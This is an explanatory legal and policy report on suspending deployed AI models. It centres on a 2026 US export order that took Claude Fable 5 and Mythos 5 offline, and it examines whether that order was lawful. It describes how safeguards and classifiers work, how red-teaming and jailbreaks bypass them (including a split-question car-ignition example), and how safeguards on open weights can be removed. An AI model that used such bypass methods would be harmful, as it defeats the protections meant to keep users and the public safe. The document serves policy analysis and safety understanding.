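# Suspending Deployed AI Models: Legal Powers, Disputes over Misuse, and Safety Testing as Evidence of Care

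## What does it mean to suspend an AI model, and why does its safety testing matter?

Suspending an AI model means stopping people from using it after its developer has deployed it, or made it available to outside users. Governments have long had powers to take contaminated drugs and faulty cars off the market, but using such powers against a deployed model is new. The disputes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models write software and analyse documents for anyone with an account, and they can also help some of those people do harm.

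On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The order followed a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's protections against misuse, and it turned a technical argument about how well those protections worked into a legal one about whether the model could stay on sale.

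### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, so an authority's ability to switch it off depends mostly on where the copies are.

Most people use a frontier model through a website or a phone app. A company that wants to build the model into its own product uses an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Either way, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and only the model's answers are sent back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change. The report classifies the first four levels as closed, including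 the one at which customers may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the API.

The developer of a closed model can easily turn it off for everyone at once by no longer answering requests. It can also cut off only some users because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, whoever deploys a model with closed weights controls every point of access and can enforce rules about acceptable use. But the developer can select users only by what it knows about them, so although it can easily close an account, sorting millions of users by citizenship may be impossible at short notice.

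Cloud resellers can also switch off access to a model. When Fable 5 came out, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered it in two ways: through Amazon Bedrock, a service that keeps customers' data within AWS's own infrastructure, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered the model. After the June order ended, Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the three cloud companies "as quickly as possible", which suggests that each route had to be switched separately. The developer's policies can still apply when a reseller provides the model. In September 2026, AWS (2026) told customers that the successor model, Fable 5.1, has extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it is offered. An authority that wants a hosted model taken offline has only a few companies to contact,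 and each knows that it provides the model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot delete the copies. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although the developer often keeps the training code and data private. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual bad actors. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Open-weight models are also harder to fix, because the developer can only publish an update and hope that people install it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user.

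Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can reverse an open release, although a developer can open a closed model at any later date. They add that many existing safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, none of which is possible with an open model. Their point is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself and so has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

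Tech Policy Press' opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an order against an open-weight model can still be useful. Most users need a hosting site to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and a US ban can reach both, so outlawing a dangerous model would make it unattractive to ordinary businesses. The piece concedes that offshore facilities and foreign users lie largely beyond US law. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A ban on domestic hosting would reduce the number of careless and amateur users, but it would miss people with the money to rent or buy computers abroad.

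Open models also limit what an order against a closed model can achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Taking a closed model offline may keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for some months, until someone releases an open model with the same ability.

Developers can place a general-purpose AI model (the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many distinct tasks) on the EU market whether or not they will be able to withdraw it later. According to the Act's *Recital 97*, such a model may come onto the market through software libraries, APIs, direct download or a physical copy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds cloud services and integration into applications.

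### The forms an order can take

Bans, recalls and suspensions of AI models differ legally in whom they bind and who keeps access, though people use the terms interchangeably.

| Form | What it requires | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The supplier stops access for a time, usually until it fixes a problem or an authority finishes an inquiry | Nobody, while it lasts |
| Restriction by user or place | The supplier shuts out particular people, countries or uses | Everyone else |
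| Withdrawal | The supplier stops offering the model | People who already have it |
| Recall | The supplier takes back or disables what customers already have | Nobody, if it works |
| Licence requirement | The supplier needs a permit before serving a given class of people | Licence holders' customers and anyone outside the class |
| Court injunction | A judge orders someone to do or stop doing a particular thing | Depends on the wording |

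The EU AI Act's *Article 3* adapts the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from the law on physical products. Withdrawal covers any measure meant to keep an AI system that is in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall covers any measure meant to get a system back to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions cover AI systems rather than models. Under the Act, a model is only a component, and becomes a system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface.

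Withdrawing a hosted model (stopping new supply) is nearly the same as recalling it (disabling existing use), because customers never hold a copy and closing the API does both at once. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it by deleting the download page, but recalling it would mean disabling copies on other people's computers.

A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban because the company may apply for permission, but its practical effect depends on timing. The US Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an is-informed letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department can do this without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. A company that receives a letter and has no licence must stop serving the people it covers that same day.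 The department can then exempt some users and leave the rest restricted, as it did when it let selected US organisations back onto Mythos 5 in late June.

The wording of an order also matters because an authority might try to control a model's weights, remote access to the model, or its answers. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on the weights alone would barely affect ordinary API users, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. To reach those users, the government has to treat remote access or the model's answers as the export.

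A court may issue an injunction ordering a developer to stop offering a model, or ordering a government to stop enforcing a suspension. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, went to court to have the June directive set aside. An authority or a court may also act before it has decided the merits. In European law, a temporary order made before an investigation has finished is called an interim measure.

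### Safeguards, and how people test them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, use safety classifiers to monitor its conversations, and review account records for patterns of abuse. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth". Each layer misses some attacks, but developers hope that few will get through all of them.

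Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and a developer who reduces one kind of mistake gets more of the other. For example, an engineer who maintains a program and a thief who wants to break into it may use the same words to ask for its security flaws. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Stronger safeguards of this kind also refuse more legitimate users, which matters when someone has to decide how much protection was enough.

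A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It can be elaborate or almost trivial. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks how to reach the ignition switch of an old car in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another, and neither question seems harmful by itself. Jailbreaks range from narrow tricks to universal ones that elicit a whole class of harmful behaviour.

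Developers use red-teaming to find jailbreaks before attackers do. People or programs try to make the model fail or cause harm. The testers may be employees, hired specialists or government experts. All three groups tested Fable 5 before its release, spending thousands of hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Red-teaming produces a record of which attacks people tried, which worked and what the developer then did. It cannot prove that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. That view helps a company under a suspension order, but Bengio and colleagues, who had no model to defend, reached a similar one. They say that many of the best models now resist most known methods, but that people keep finding new ones.

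Such a record also has a limited scope. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads open weights gets the trained refusals but can run the model without the other safeguards. The refusals are not very durable either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove, and Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken them. A court or regulator can therefore learn fairly little about an altered copy on someone else's machine from a hosted model's good test result.

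### Two routes to liability

Suppose an electric heater sets fire to its owner's living room. The owner can sue the manufacturer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The owner has to show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a sensible manufacturer would have done, and that this lapse caused the fire. The manufacturer's tests are central to the case. If its engineers left the heater running overnight, saw it overheat and shipped it anyway, the owner has a strong claim. If they tested it properly and the fire came from something no sensible engineer would have looked for, the claim should fail, even if the damage is the same.

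Under strict product liability, the owner doesn't have to show that the company was careless, only that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire. A loose wire is enough, even if the factory was careful. US law also recognises defects of design and of warning, where the contrast with negligence is less clear because many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Test results still matter under strict liability, but as evidence of what the product does and what a safer version would have cost. With AI, there is also a dispute over whether a model is a "product" at all.

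Now suppose the owner had draped wet laundry over the heater. The company will say that the owner misused it. Under either route, the likely reply is that people do dry laundry on heaters and the maker should have expected it. The EU AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Developers of frontier models expect people to attempt jailbreaks, which is why they pay red teams. They would find it hard to call an attempt unforeseeable afterwards, but they can say that they made success difficult.

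### Why the same tests come up each time

The quality of a model's safeguards can decide whether it stays online. As Rozenshtein reads the June order, the government would need to show that the existing guardrails were insufficient before it could ban all foreign access, and the two sides disagreed about the facts on that point. Safeguards can also decide who gets blamed for a harmful use. The harm looks like the attacker's doing if they spent weeks defeating strong safeguards, but much more like the developer's if one reworded sentence was enough. In a negligence claim, whether the developer took "reasonable care" will in practice depend largely on how it tested the model and responded to the results.

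However, the same evidence can lead to different conclusions in a suspension decision and a negligence claim. An authority considering a suspension assesses future risk and may act before anyone has been harmed, while a court hearing a negligence claim examines what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. A jailbreak discovered a week after release might therefore justify suspending the model without showing that the developer was careless. Testing can also count against the developer. If a red team finds a serious weakness and the developer releases the model anyway, even very thorough testing can become the claimant's strongest evidence. Developers might conclude that testing less thoroughly is legally safer, and any rule that gives weight to safety testing has to address that incentive.

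There is also no agreed scale for rating the severity of what the tests find. Anthropic objected in June that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, frontier developers could release almost nothing. Accepting that objection still leaves open how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and by Anthropic's own account the industry had no common way to measure severity. Without one, developers had no standard for deciding which findings to fix first, nor did governments have one for deciding when to step in.

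## What did the United States do to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and was it lawful?

Before the June release, Anthropic and the US government already disagreed about who could use the Mythos models. In April 2026, Anthropic finished a first Mythos model that could find unknown security flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. It kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies, and then to about 40 more, so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools.

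*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then approved 111 more organisations as users, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news accounts named as the firm, denied any link with China. By then, before Fable 5 was released, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

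### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had arranged with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

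On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or take the model off the market. Herrera and Nolan report that Commerce set a 90-minute deadline and imposed the controls afterwards, but according to a customer's later lawsuit, Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the order itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

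Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order. US export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as one in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. With a week's notice, Anthropic might have kept some American businesses online by having them certify their users. The government itself used a list of approved organisations when it began restoring access to Mythos 5 two weeks later.

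### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former head of the administration's AI policy, gave its account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. He argued that a company that called its own technology a cyberweapon could hardly treat a way to use that weapon as a minor matter.

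Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a much smaller problem, one narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of it, and the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order and concluded that other public models could do the same work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it.

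Both accounts accept that Amazon found a bypass, that officials asked for action and that Anthropic left Fable 5 online until the letter came. They disagree mainly about how dangerous the bypass was, which is a technical question. A repair within 90 minutes was probably never possible, since Anthropic trained a new safety classifier against the reported technique during the two weeks after the order. The company could have withdrawn the model but declined to, so Sacks's claim that it refused to "fix" the flaw is probably fair only if "fix" includes withdrawal.

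Neither account explains why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little for a version that already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. A third explanation fits better. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos and feared that the group could copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report relied on a single source, described as a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks use of its products from inside China. The report is consistent with Lutnick's letter, which gave the risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern as the reason for the controls.

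Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic and suggested that the department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

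Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, which gives his denial some support. But that was a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The security agencies were worried about Mythos before Amazon's report, and their worries seem genuine enough to explain why officials wanted to act. Those worries do not explain why officials chose the harshest measure for Anthropic, and the public evidence neither proves nor rules out a political motive for that choice.

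### How the controls came off

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Talks at the Commerce Department had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which may be impossible. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models.

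Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under full control, so the public still had neither model while the selected organisations had the more dangerous one. That order of events makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the model than if the safeguards were the whole problem.

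On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, lists the three commitments that the letter attributes to Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

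As its side of the arrangement, Anthropic promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 did not return to all its previous users. This was because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its other domestic and foreign partners, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

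Lutnick kept Commerce's power to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The full commitments are secret, so customers cannot judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute controlling exports with both civilian and military uses, and on the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issues under that Act. Mayer Brown identifies one provision from each.

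The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The provision helps Lutnick in one respect. One example it gives of an interim control is telling a person that a licence is required, so Congress had in mind the method of an is-informed letter.

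The difficulty is that, before any letter is sent, Section 4817 requires the government to have identified the technologies it controls through an interagency process with public notice and a chance to comment. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed such a process and, if not, what entitled it to do otherwise. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

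Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that Commerce does not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter. Kessler fairly described how these letters usually work, but his testimony does not answer the objection under section 4817, because the power to send a letter without sign-off does not supply the earlier finding that the model belongs to a controllable class of technology.

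The second provision, section 744.22(b), does not require such a finding. Commerce may tell a company it needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the order covered every foreign person in every country, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

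The department can reply that the provision covers diversion as well as direct sale. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a front company in Singapore or Dubai, so some controls on friendly countries make sense. This argument would justify asking for more proof of identity in risky places, but it gives weaker support for a ban on Canadians. American citizens can also pass on what a model produces, so nationality is a poor guide to the risk of diversion. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

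The two provisions look stronger together than separately. Section 4817 has no list of countries, but it calls for a public process first. Section 744.22(b) lets the government act quickly by private letter, but it is limited to military intelligence in particular places. Lutnick's order was worldwide and immediate, and it is doubtful that either provision alone supports both.

Commerce has sent is-informed letters regularly in recent years, mostly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China. Just Security explains that such a letter typically names particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes and often comes shortly before a public rule. A chip company that receives one stops a few shipments, whereas the letter to Anthropic affected hundreds of millions of users.

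### Is a running model "technology"?

Export controls apply only to "items", which the regulations define as commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The blueprint for a centrifuge clearly qualifies, since an engineer needs it to build the machine.

A general-purpose model is harder to tie to a particular item than a blueprint is. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not name any controlled item whose development, production or use depends on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

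The model weights fit the rules better, since someone can copy the file and carry it abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, partly because it "stifled American innovation". In June 2026, a year after abandoning a published control on weights, Commerce was claiming power over whole models. It could have written a new control. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary classification, known as 0Y521, which would have let Commerce publish the technical features that concerned it and apply the same threshold to every developer.

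Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein proposed a different legal argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology, because working instructions for a cyberattack could be information that somebody needs to use controlled hacking software. This is probably the most natural way to apply the definition to an AI service, and it matches what officials said they feared. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not rely on this argument. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, whereas an order based on dangerous answers would have had to identify those answers and the controlled items they related to. Such an order would also have left most uses unrestricted, because something like a contract summary is not technology under any reading.

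Anthropic might also have claimed the exception in section 734.7 for software that is already widely disseminated, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But the argument is awkward because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without ever publishing the software. The company would have difficulty arguing both that users receive nothing controlled because the weights are secret and that the model is already public.

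### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if the models are technology, Commerce can require a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer. An ordinary export means sending or taking an item out of the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because an engineer can memorise a secret and take it home.

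Suppose a Canadian programmer in California asks Fable 5 to check some code. The programmer gets text back but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review doubts that anything has been "released" in such a case. It cites Commerce's own explanation of a 2016 rule, according to which briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology.

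The department's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. A rival that does this well can gain much of the original model's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, so it would be embarrassing for the company to deny that access can transfer ability.

The deemed-export rule, however, leaves out a close parallel: object code, the version of a program that computers run, translated from the source code programmers write. People can hardly read object code, but an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of this laborious reconstruction is not enough to make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not be enough for access to a model. The distillation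 argument also doesn't justify everything the department did. It supports limits on people who send millions of queries, but a small firm in Toronto with an ordinary subscription is not doing that.

For users abroad, the main legal obstacle is the department's own guidance. Mayer Brown describes three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export when the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In his letter, Lutnick nevertheless treated API access as a controlled release. An agency may reverse a settled interpretation, but it normally has to acknowledge the change and explain it. Lutnick appears simply to have assumed he had the power.

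Congress has also acted as though the bureau lacked power over remote access. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its Senate sponsors said the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July 2026 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

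A pending bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. This bill also has a different main target, since its supporters want to stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to rent advanced chips they may not buy. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for that purpose. Even if the Senate text became law, it might not cover a person who asks a model a question.

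Commerce has since acted on the chip problem by itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes an interim final rule issued on 16 November 2026 that covers advanced chips and some foreign data-centre activities involving remote access to computing power. Because the rule deals with computing power, it does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export. But the department did at least put this control into a published regulation that applies to a whole industry.

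The legal case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who could work directly with the weights. Giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, if the weights are technology at all. Yet Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls when it first relaxed the order. Rozenshtein had warned that barring them might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

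### The case for acting first

Lawyers who defend the order put most weight on timing. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a quick, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice. It argues that officials who believe a jailbreak could give foreign users dangerous abilities should stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. The firm calls the government's case "persuasive". Hoefer makes a similar policy argument that a government that waits for proof may act too late, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

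The argument for the order has considerable merit. On 12 June, officials had a credible warning from a company with a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic itself described the model as exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Few customers had built much on it, since it had been released only three days earlier. If the warning proved exaggerated, the government could lift the order, as it did, but nobody could have undone a successful attack on a bank. Congress included interim controls in section 4817 because technology can move faster than rulemaking.

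Hoefer distinguishes two views of when such a control is justified. On the incremental-risk view, officials ask whether the model adds much to what an adversary can already do with other tools. On the capability-based view, a dangerous ability is enough to justify the control, even if other models have it too. The capability-based view is much easier to apply because officials don't need to track every other model, but it would cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic's defence rests on the incremental-risk view. In later tests, the company found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

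Section 4817 tends to support the incremental view. When the government identifies an emerging technology, it has to consider how far other countries have developed it and whether controls would limit its spread. Those requirements would have given Anthropic's comparison legal weight, but no one carried out the identification process.

The precautionary argument can explain why Commerce moved in an afternoon without consulting the public, but it does not make remote use of a model an export if the Act does not treat it as one. On 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but already doubted that remote use counted as an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Given the letter's text, the opinions and the object-code rule, the better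 reading is that Commerce exceeded its authority when it restricted ordinary API users, though its claim over the weights is considerably stronger.

### Who could review the order

An order that exceeds an agency's powers can remain in force until someone persuades a court to set it aside. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary, badly explained or contrary to law. But section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under that Act from the usual judicial review and the usual duty to consult the public.

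The remaining arguments are that the order violates the Constitution or that it is *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers that Congress granted. Courts rarely accept the second argument, which requires a plain violation of the statute and not merely a better reading of it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried it after Commerce put the company on an export blacklist, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the listing. Much of the case against the June order depends on the department's past guidance, which is persuasive evidence of what "export" means but is not a clear prohibition by Congress. The missing identification process under section 4817 may be the stronger point, since the statute itself requires that process and the general exemption does not obviously cancel the requirement.

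Congress could question the order, and did, but had no quick way to reverse it. At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the decision had rested on a phone call and said it came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before releasing a model. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

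Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, which brought its models back in less than three weeks, probably faster than a lawsuit would have. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225).

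Legion was well placed to complain. Many other American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered, and the government could blame Anthropic for that. But some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work in Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had identified those users perfectly. Legion anticipated the government's argument in its complaint, which TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and merely obeyed under threat of enforcement.

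Legion argued that the directive went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

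The government lifted the controls seven days after Legion filed. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government can argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to set aside. Legion's best reply would be that a defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct if it remains free to resume, and Lutnick expressly reserved that option in his letter of 30 June. No reports of a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement had appeared by early December 2026.

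## What other powers can US authorities use against a deployed model, and what limits them?

As far as public records show, export controls are the only power a US authority has used to withdraw a frontier model from the public. Congress has never passed a law on suspending AI models, so officials who want to stop one have to use a power Congress wrote for another purpose, such as military purchasing or false advertising. Most of these powers affect only some of a model's users.

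| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | What it can stop | Speed | Use on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access framework | White House, National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Hacking abilities above a secret threshold | Nothing without the developer's consent | Up to 30 days of government access | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Defense Secretary; agency heads | Written finding of a security risk | Government purchases and contractors' work on them | Days | Claude, March 2026 |
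| Defense Production Act | President | National defence need | Little; it mainly compels supply | Days | Threatened, never used |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Declared emergency with a foreign source | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Same day | None found |
| Consumer protection order | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practice | A product, or a model built on misused data | Usually years; days with a court order | Smaller models only |
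| Injunction under state law | A judge, at the request of a state or private party | Unlawful or unfair conduct | Whatever the judge specifies | Days to years | Requested against frontier developers |

### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the June export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together.

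Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a company and the government could agree to keep it from the public indefinitely. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days end while the two sides still disagree about a flaw. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day review.

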